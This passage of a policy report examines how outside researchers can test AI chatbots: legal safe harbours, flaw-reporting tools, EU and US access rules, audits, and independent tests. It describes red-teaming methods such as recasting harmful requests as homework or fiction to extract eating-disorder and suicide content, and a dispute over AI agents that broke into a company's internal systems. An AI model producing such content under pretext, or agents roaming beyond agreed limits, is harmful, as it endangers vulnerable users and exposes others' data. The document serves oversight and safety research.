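Protection from account suspension is harder to provide than a promise not to sue. A company can take its time deciding whether to sue, but its moderation system has to react quickly to a suspicious account, and a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an abuser's. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to distinguish researchers from abusers, and think a combination may work best.

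One option is to let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would give access to researchers in its own network and be responsible for any misuse the company traced to it. The company would no longer pick individual researchers, although it could still favour friendly organisations when choosing partners, as the paper acknowledges.

The other way is to review accounts after the system flags them. The group studying suicidal teenagers would first register its members, account, topic and timetable. When the system flagged its messages, the company would check whether the group belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the messages fit the registered plan, and whether the group has broken the disclosure rules. If the company still suspended the account, the group could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps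 30 days.

Requiring researchers to belong to a recognised institution is hard to reconcile with the idea that conduct should matter more than identity. The paper's best-documented case of suspension is that of the artist Reid Southen, who showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted film images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or explanation. Southen, who is also one of the paper's authors, might not qualify for protection under this sketch because he is an independent artist. A better version would let people without an institution register too, perhaps with a non-profit willing to vouch for the project.

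### How much research is lost

The paper's survey of seven companies shows that researchers had little protection in early 2024. OpenAI came closest to a full legal safe harbour. It had added "academic model safety research" to its policy after reading a draft of the paper, though the scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. Cohere's usage policy allowed people to stress-test its system if they reported what they found, but made no promise about lawsuits. Google, Inflection and Midjourney offered no safe harbour.

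Researchers could not easily contest a suspension either. The survey could find an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any real reason for blocking a request. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Longpre and colleagues know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended the most. Most of the details are missing because the suspended researchers wanted to stay anonymous. A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company may also block their credit card and email address.

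The paper also describes subtler effects. Researchers wait to see whether someone else gets into trouble first, choose milder topics, or share a worrying result with a few friends instead of publishing it.

This is fairly good evidence that deterrence happens, but weak evidence of how much. It comes from the authors' own experience and from informal conversations. As they note, the sample leaves out people who gave up before they started, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. The sample could also make the problem look larger, since people with a bad experience have more reason to help write a paper about it. The same paper says that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Nobody has counted the studies that researchers abandoned, and doing so would be hard.

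The argument for a safe harbour holds even if companies rarely punish good-faith researchers, because promising not to punish them would then require little change from the companies. If companies punish them often, researchers badly need the promise.

### What companies accept in 2026

By 2026 the leading companies had clearer ways to report a flaw, but most of these were still security programmes. A June 2026 paper on FLARE-AI by Longpre and colleagues compares 12 reporting systems, four of which belong to AI developers.

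| Reporting channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bug bounties for other organisations. Google sends reports of harmful content to separate channels, and its programme covers only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines.

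Someone who finds that ChatGPT encourages suicidal users would therefore turn to OpenAI's content form, the only one of the four designed for reporting harmful behaviour. It is also the only one without a route to public disclosure or any arrangement for sharing reports with other organisations. The form may suit a parent who wants the company to look at one terrible conversation, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to publish findings about a pattern. FLARE-AI also defines an incident as an event that has already caused harm, so a test with simulated users, which harms nobody, might not count.

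A company can give researchers a place to send reports without promising not to punish them for what they send. In OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, members whom OpenAI suspends can appeal only to OpenAI, which falls short of the independent review in the 2024 proposal.

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for companies to adopt for AI research, building on the one it already had for security. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to relax conflicting terms of service and to support researchers if a third party pursues them. With common wording, researchers no longer need a lawyer to read every company's policy. But the framework binds only the companies that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control.

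### Shared reporting and FLARE-AI

Many flaws affect several companies' products. If a certain style of conversation leads one chatbot to reinforce a delusion, it may well lead others to do the same. In 2025 Longpre and many of the same researchers proposed a common format for reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a central body to pass each report to everyone affected.

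FLARE-AI turns part of this into a working tool. Between June and August 2025 its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that many AI researchers did not know the companies' reporting channels existed. Others had found a flaw in several companies' models and wanted to know where to report it. They usually needed to send it to several places, each with its own form. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

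A reporter using FLARE-AI fills in one form, which shows further questions depending on the kind of flaw. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can then download the report and handle it themselves, or send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once. The tool accepts reports of hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, so findings from a test with simulated users would qualify.

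Developers told the team that they need to know more than a model's name. The same model can run in an app, through an API or inside another company's product, with different settings in each. Reporting these details should also improve research on mental health, where a result from the API may not hold in the app.

FLARE-AI gives people some protection by letting them file reports anonymously. But a company can still suspend the account a researcher used for testing, and a researcher who publishes under her own name gives up her anonymity. The form is also better suited to harms that are easy to describe and reproduce, such as a single reply that explains how to hide an eating disorder, than to a delusion that grows over three weeks of conversation.

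### The Cathedral dispute

A dispute in October 2026 showed why it matters who judges good faith. Cathedral, a young security company founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. It was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security testers. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based largely on the Washington Post's, gives the fullest account of the disagreement.

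According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced models. Cathedral presented this as a warning that ordinary business software can expose even the most advanced organisations. It said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as good practice requires, and had reported the flaws to Anthropic and the software suppliers concerned.

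Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. It said Cathedral had reached parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, model weights or AI code. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

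Cathedral sells security tools and has contracts with federal agencies, so an alarming result is good advertising, while Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem that Anthropic could have managed better. His opinion supports the value of the finding but doesn't establish whether Cathedral kept to the rules. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither account has been independently confirmed.

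Anthropic's complaints should be considered separately from one another. The claim that Cathedral exaggerated is about interpretation, and Anthropic can answer it by publishing its own view. It should not affect legal protection, since otherwise a company could withdraw protection from anyone who described a flaw too vividly. The alleged rule-breaking and non-disclosure are relevant to protection, because a safe harbour depends on researchers following the rules and making the required disclosures.

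Under the duties that Longpre and colleagues set out, a tester who comes across confidential data must stop and report it. The data in Cathedral's report is varied enough that it is reasonable to ask whether its agents found it all at once or carried on after the first discovery. A neutral reviewer could probably find out by comparing Anthropic's access records with the agents' logs, and could also check whether the programme's rules covered other companies' software. Without such a reviewer, the public has to choose between the accounts of Anthropic and Cathedral, which both have a stake in the answer.

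The case is a poor guide to research on harmful outputs in one respect, because Cathedral entered systems that held other people's information, while a researcher who pretends to be a suicidal teenager in her own account sees only what the chatbot writes to her. If companies can run programmes that invite strangers to attack their computers, it's hard to see why they should refuse to protect people who merely talk to their products.

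### Objections

Companies worry that bad actors would pose as researchers. Abdo and Longpre and colleagues both reply that protection depends on what people did, which someone can check afterwards. A fraudster who claims to be a researcher has no report to show and no plan on file, and can still be sued.

Reviewing research after the fact works well for the legal promise and less well for the technical one. If someone uses a protected account to get help with a biological weapon, a review a month later comes too late. Companies therefore have good reason to require advance approval for weapons tests and to keep their filters running. Tests for mental health harms carry much less risk, because a chatbot that gives bad advice to an invented patient harms nobody. A company could protect these tests broadly while still requiring approval for weapons tests. Longpre and colleagues concede that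 the trade-off between protecting research and preventing misuse needs more empirical study.

More recent proposals attach more conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend "targeted" safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established best practice. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and can hold nobody responsible. For instance, if a careless tester leaked a customer's records, the customer should still be able to sue. A company's promise to give up its own claims would not affect that right, but a law that protected researchers against all claims might remove it.

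Privacy is a serious objection to only some research. Tests with invented users expose no real person's conversations, but a tester may find a flaw that reveals other people's chats. In that case, the duty to stop, report the flaw and delete the data is about as good a rule as anyone has suggested, though it relies on the tester's honesty because a company can't easily verify deletion.

The main limitation of a safe harbour is that it provides no data. Researchers with full protection could measure how often ChatGPT shows a crisis message to simulated users who hint at suicide, and repeat the test after every update. But they could not check OpenAI's 0.15% figure without the logs, and the system that displays crisis messages may not be the one that produced that figure. Longpre and colleagues present their proposal as a minimum that deeper access could build on.

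## Access as a legal right

A safe harbour doesn't give researchers access to a company's records, and an access agreement gives it only to people the company has chosen. Supporters of a legal right want the rules on who can see the records to be set by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already sets such rules for the largest online services, and in August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules.

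### Why the company should not decide

When companies choose which studies to support, the published research can mislead even if every study is honest. Suppose ten university groups ask a chatbot company for data, and it accepts the three with the least threatening questions. All three papers may be accurate and free of company edits, but readers will still get too favorable a picture of the product because the other seven studies were never done. Taking away the company's right to block publication wouldn't help, since it chose the studies before there was anything to publish.

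Voluntary access also penalises openness. A company that shares its figures on users in crisis can expect alarming headlines. A rival that shares nothing avoids them, though its users may be no better off. If the law makes every large company share such figures, none of them is at a disadvantage for being honest. A company that wants outsiders to study its product therefore has some reason to favour a legal duty to share data.

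Voluntary access can also end without warning. Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) notes that X withdrew free research access in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says that before the DSA, researchers depended on the platforms' voluntary initiatives, which limited what they could study.

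### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the DSA covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It creates two kinds of access. Researchers, including those at non-profits, can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. Only vetted researchers, whom a public authority has approved, can get access to the company's internal data, including private chatbot conversations.

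Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The one in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For OpenAI, that is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland.

Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, sets out the main rules. The details come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in October 2025. A university group that wanted to check OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning would go through these steps:

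1. The group applies through an EU website. Its members must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can protect the data, that they need it, and that they will use it to study "systemic risks" in the EU or what companies do about them. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request", which sets the date for access and the technical and legal conditions.
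3. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
4. If OpenAI still objects, it can ask for mediation and pay for it. The regulator can decline to take part, and if mediation fails, its decision stands.
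5. OpenAI provides the data, along with the documentation that researchers need to understand it.

The group could also apply through the regulator in its own country, but that regulator gives only an initial opinion. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, applicants don't have to live in the EU as long as they study risks there.

OpenAI could also go to court. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law and meet tight deadlines. The Commission's regulation treats commercial considerations as grounds for changing how researchers see the data, for example by adding security requirements. Those considerations alone don't automatically justify refusing access.

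The regulation's examples of what researchers can request closely match what is missing from OpenAI's figures. They include users' engagement histories, data on moderation systems, and the results of a company's tests of new features. A group could ask how many users in crisis OpenAI's detection system catches and how many others it flags by mistake. It could also ask for the results of any test of reminders to take a break. If OpenAI never ran such a test, though, Article 40 doesn't require it to run one.

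### What the company cannot control

Article 40 gives the company no right to read or approve a draft. The researchers must publish their findings whatever the company thinks of them, subject to users' data protection rights.

The company can't end the access either. Only the regulator can, after it investigates, gives the researcher a chance to respond, and finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions. The company also can't add its own rules on deleting data or using standard software if they would hinder the research, unless the regulator has written them into the request.

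Companies could still regain some control through contracts. The regulator considers any proposed non-disclosure agreement when it sets the conditions, and Matheson lists signing agreements among the last steps before access. A company might propose a clause that lets it check drafts for trade secrets, and a cautious regulator might accept. But the regulator must publish an overview of the conditions, so outsiders would have a chance of spotting such a clause.

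### The first requests

The early results are poor. In *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how their team applied on the first possible day, 28 October 2025, for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it found that the application failed five of the seven criteria.

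Some of the failures were technicalities. The applicants worked full time at two Dutch universities but failed to prove it because their documents weren't in one of the Irish regulator's official languages. The more substantial failures were that the team had not sufficiently justified the data it wanted or shown that it could keep the data secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that research on such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They now advise applicants to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

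Few researchers have applied for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports on an Irish survey in which 103 researchers planned to make 602 applications in the first year. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months in, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

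By mid-September they had approved none, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, summarised in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. However, AlgorithmWatch described only making a request, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have meant the application.

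Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. So researchers have to guess what data a company has and then explain why they need it.

### Enforcement against X

The Commission has fined a company for obstructing researchers, though so far only over public data. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for three breaches: blocking researchers' access to public data, misleading blue checkmarks, and an inadequate advertising archive. X has also contested a German court order to share data with researchers (*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2025).

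In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its DSA violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, so researchers waited more than two and a half years for a plan. Nobody yet knows how the Commission would respond to a company that refused to hand over internal data, because no regulator had requested such data from a company by September.

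### Is ChatGPT covered?

ChatGPT is covered, but the extra duties start only in January 2027, and it is unclear how much of the product they apply to. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer users' prompts, including by searching the web. It also lists risks to users' physical and mental well-being among those OpenAI must assess, so research on mental health harms should qualify.

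It is still unclear whether the right of access covers ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, but these are only some of its users, and a conversation need not involve any search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network and not the messaging service.

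If Article 40 covered only ChatGPT's web searches, researchers could study which news sites it cites but not most of the conversations that families are suing over. Someone who spends three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a paranoid theory may never trigger a search. Rules for search engines would be even harder to apply to an AI agent that deletes a stranger's files.

Researchers can probably also request data on AI features inside other designated services, such as Google's search summaries or the Grok chatbot on X. Article 40 does not apply to stand-alone chatbots that the Commission has not designated, such as Claude, even if many vulnerable people use them.

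### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The final code requires signatories to have independent outsiders test models that may pose systemic risks before releasing them. The code exempts a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

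The code is vague about how much access evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They suggest that the lowest standard would let evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and the highest would let them fully examine the model's inner workings.

The final code does ban signatories from retaliating against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for their tests or for publishing their findings. This should rule out lawsuits and closed accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use it to delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases,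 such as when publishing the finding would make the risk worse. This limit is much better for researchers than the publication clause in OpenAI's testing contracts, which sets no deadline for approval.

Two things limit the code's value for research on harm from deployed products. The company still selects the evaluators, though it must publish its criteria, and the ban protects only those evaluators. The code also concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must consider other systemic risks, including those to public health, but a company could argue that its treatment of suicidal users doesn't pose a systemic risk.

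### The United States

American researchers have no equivalent of Article 40. The earliest serious model was the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of senators first proposed in 2021 but Congress did not pass. It would have required social media companies to supply data for research projects that the National Science Foundation approved.

Later laws and bills deal with AI directly, but they mostly provide for public disclosure or government inspection. The AI policy publication *Transformer* described the three main federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

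| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Companion chatbot operators report crisis referrals to the state each year from July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state |
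| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Not passed | Social media data for approved researchers |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | Evaluations under a new regulator, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

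SB 53 is about catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that harms its users one at a time. SB 243 is more relevant because it will produce a public count of how often companion chatbots refer users to crisis services. But a company could report more referrals because more users are in crisis or because its detection has improved, and outsiders would need the underlying data to tell which.

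The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the deepest access to the companies. Its evaluators would resemble the METR staff at Anthropic, except that the government would send them, so a company couldn't choose who examines it. The act wouldn't help a university psychologist who wants to study delusions, and the public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish what they found.

### Audits with graded assurance

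Legislators could instead require companies to hire independent auditors. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require annual third-party audits. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a detailed system for auditing the leading AI companies. It would rely on insurance and government purchasing rules, as well as regulation, to get companies to take part.

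The auditors would see confidential material, check the company's claims about safety and security, and publish their conclusions. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust the result. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more for themselves and assess the whole company. By level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI companies generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4.

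Much of this comes from financial auditing, where an accountant examines a company's private books so that investors don't have to take its word. The proposal would create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm.

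The proposal could also share the best-known weakness of financial auditing, that the company under examination pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives but do not settle on one. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations might get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

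The proposed audits would cover some harms from deployed products, including addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. An auditor could test the detection system behind OpenAI's 0.15% figure and report whether the figure was sound. But auditors mainly check a company against existing standards and the company's own claims. Researchers also need to ask questions that no standard covers yet, such as whether a chatbot's memory of past conversations makes delusions worse. The public might also see only a summary or a redacted report. For both reasons, audits would complement researchers' access to data but could not replace it.

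### Privacy, trade secrets and delay

Privacy is the most serious objection to a legal right of access. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts have not agreed to let university researchers read those conversations, and under the EU rules the company's legal duty to share data can replace their consent. Platforms made a similar argument against Article 40, claiming that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Weller answered that the same platforms regularly sell such data. This is a fair criticism of the platforms, but it would do little to reassure users who object both to the sale of their data and to its use in research.

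The safeguards in the Commission's regulation are a better answer. The regulator can require researchers to work in a data clean room, with individual logins and a record of everything they do. A group that wanted to count users in crisis could run its own detection system there and take away only the totals. The group would still have to read some conversations to check that the system worked. That seems acceptable if the sample is small and someone has removed names and other identifying details first.

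Article 40 handles trade secrets fairly well. A company can cite them to object to a request, but it has to explain the danger of disclosure and suggest another way to give researchers what they need. Details of how a detection system works are sensitive because people could use them to evade it, but researchers could examine those details in a clean room too.

Delay is harder to fix. If the regulator takes its full 80 working days, the company contests the request and mediation runs to its limit, nearly eight months will pass before researchers see any data, even if everyone meets every deadline. A group that applied for ChatGPT data at the start of January 2027 could wait until about September. The logs would still help explain what happened to users in 2026, but they would be a poor way to warn people who were by then using a newer model. Regulators could shorten the wait by approving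 standard requests in advance, such as a quarterly count of conversations that show signs of crisis.

### Who counts as a researcher

A legal right of access takes the choice of researchers away from the company and gives much of it to the state, which has its own preferences about research. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which would have approved projects under the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, cancelled grants for misinformation research because the work no longer matched the agency's priorities. It could also reject requests for company data on subjects the government dislikes.

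The EU system has better protection against this. The law lists the criteria, none of which concerns a researcher's opinions, and the regulator must give reasons for a refusal. But one regulator, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated before ChatGPT and the others joined the list, and Ireland benefits from hosting the companies' European headquarters. That doesn't show bias, and the regulator's reasons for refusing the TikTok request look ordinary. Still, a small agency with a long queue could slow research down unintentionally.

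The criteria also exclude many people who have done useful work. Steven Adler, the independent researcher who read Allan Brooks's chats, would probably not qualify for internal data, and neither would a newspaper. Smaller universities may qualify but lack the lawyers and security staff that a successful application seems to need. A sensible reform would let them all apply through an established research organisation that takes responsibility for the data. Regulators should also publish their refusals, with reasons. At present they have to publish an overview only of the requests they approve, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they reject one kind of researcher more often than another.

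## Research without company cooperation

Much of what the public knows about harm from chatbots comes from journalists and independent researchers who have no special access to company data. They can pose as users, ask real users for their chats, survey the public, collect incident reports, or read documents made public in lawsuits. Some researchers who could get more access from a company prefer to work this way.

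### Why refuse access

A researcher who takes nothing from a company can ask any question and publish any answer. When METR reported that OpenAI's approval right had not changed its conclusions, readers had to take METR's word for it. A group with no contract doesn't need to give readers any such assurance, because the company never had any power over its draft.

The company also doesn't know a test is under way, so it can't give the testers a more careful version of the product. Government auditors seem to value this secrecy too. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office tested the four chatbots covertly that spring.

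Other people can also check and repeat research done without a company's cooperation, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with the company's study of 3 million chats. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and advocacy group, reported that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to simulated 13-year-olds. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). MyNorthwest's *Tech Talk* reported that a radio station, KIRO Newsradio, ran its own test and confirmed some of the claims.

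Researchers lose little by refusing a company's help with this kind of research. The accounts can be free, and OpenAI's research credits pay for the API, not the app that teenagers use. Researchers lose much more by refusing help when they study how many people a product harms.

### The test of four teenage accounts

CCDH, by then renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, returned to the subject in October 2026. OpenAI had since introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and promised to extend its parental alerts to disordered eating, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. CCDH examined whether these protections worked and published the results in November as *Safety Not Found*.

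*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the test in detail. The researchers opened four free accounts, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, and entered the user's age as 13 on each. They linked each account to a parent's account and left it unused for at least a day. Between 13 and 16 October, they asked the same 30 questions on every account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, and started a new conversation for each question.

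The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that an answer counted as harmful if it gave information that could enable the behaviour, encouraged it, or made it seem normal. An answer with a crisis hotline and a warning still counted if it also contained enabling information. The rule is reasonable but strict, since a frank answer to a worried teenager might contain some of the same facts.

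The researchers then went back to the 71 answers they had judged safe and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often presenting the question as homework or fiction. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in 49 of these cases, which raised the total to 98 out of 120, or 82%. In one test it took 57 seconds to write a goodbye note to the child's parents. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, and CCDH counted the attempts it couldn't finish as safe, so the 82% figure is, if anything, too low.

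The 41% describes ChatGPT's answers to direct questions from a list that CCDH wrote to be difficult, while the 82% is how often ChatGPT failed at least once against an adult who kept trying. Neither percentage measures how likely an ordinary 13-year-old is to get a harmful answer.

### The missing warnings

The British and Irish parent accounts each got a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish account later got a second one. The researchers checked the American and Canadian accounts for at least five days after the tests ended and found no warnings. None of the four accounts got a warning about eating disorders, although CCDH had judged half of the first answers on that subject harmful.

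CCDH said ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The claim is true if every worrying conversation should produce its own alert, but OpenAI's reviewers decide case by case whether to contact a parent. Two out of four parents got a warning when the results are counted by family.

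Two out of four is a poor result for a feature that parents may rely on in an emergency, but four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if they were a random sample of linked accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of parents who get a warning would run from about 7% to 93%.

The difference between the countries is more informative because all four accounts sent the same questions. OpenAI therefore can't explain the lack of alerts in the United States and Canada by saying that the questions weren't worrying enough. Perhaps the alerts work differently there, or two reviewers reached different decisions about similar chats, or ChatGPT's answers varied enough to affect what the detection system flagged. An outsider can't tell which, because no alert arrives whether the system missed the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided to do nothing.

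OpenAI has a better excuse for the second round of questions. A July 2026 update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish edition of its page on parental controls, describes its newly expanded alerts as narrow and not intended for fictional writing or abstract questions. A reviewer who saw a request for a goodbye note in a homework story might reasonably have decided not to alert the parents, although a teenager in trouble might ask in the same way.

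OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings, and objected that CCDH's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. That objection has little bearing on whether ChatGPT did what OpenAI promised parents, though it would be a good one against a ranking of chatbots.

The Canadian Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) used multi-step attacks to compare several companies' systems. The share of harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system for developers to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer product.

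The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is independent of OpenAI, but it isn't neutral. Its *ChatGPT is exploiting vulnerable users. Help us stop it* is a petition, and the group says its 2025 research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. A campaigning group has a reason to choose alarming questions and judge borderline answers harshly. No contract makes the answers here confidential, so readers can guard against this by looking at the questions and answers themselves, as the Associated Press did in 2025.

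### Getting more from a test account

Researchers can make these tests more realistic by running them in the app that families use. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) first used the API to cheaply refine a large set of prompts in seven risk areas, including physical harm and health advice. Trained people then typed the prompts into the ordinary app from a child's account while watching the linked parent's inbox. Readers should know that the paper gives a Microsoft address for correspondence and that Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, though this doesn't discredit the work.

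Comparisons are often more useful than single percentages. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* describes a CCDH test that sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5 was more likely to give a harmful response. Even if the prompts were unlike anything a real teenager would write, that can't easily explain the difference, because both models received the same ones.

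Test accounts can't show how an answer affects a person, because the simulated child who receives a zero-calorie meal plan has no eating disorder and doesn't follow the plan. CCDH also started a new conversation for each of its first 120 questions, although OpenAI admits that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, so the test could have missed some of the worst behaviour. It could also have overstated how often ordinary users see bad behaviour.

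### Donated chats

To study long conversations with real people, researchers can ask users to donate their chat histories, as Jared Moore did in a study of 19 people. Donors can also tell the researcher what happened after they closed the window, which the company's logs don't show. With their permission, the researcher could interview their families or see their medical records.

Self-selection can distort the results in either direction. Let *p* be the true share of users whom a chatbot has harmed, and suppose that they are *r* times as likely as other users to donate. Then

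share of donors harmed = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose, hypothetically, that 0.1% of users have been harmed. If harmed users are 20 times as likely as others to donate their chats, about 2% of donors will have been harmed. If they are half as likely, the figure will be about 0.05%. Researchers rarely know the real ratio, and harmed users could plausibly be either more or less likely to donate. Someone who is angry with OpenAI has a reason to donate, while someone who is ashamed of what they wrote, or who still believes the delusion, has a reason not to. Collecting more chats in the same way doesn't reduce this bias.

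### Surveys and case reports

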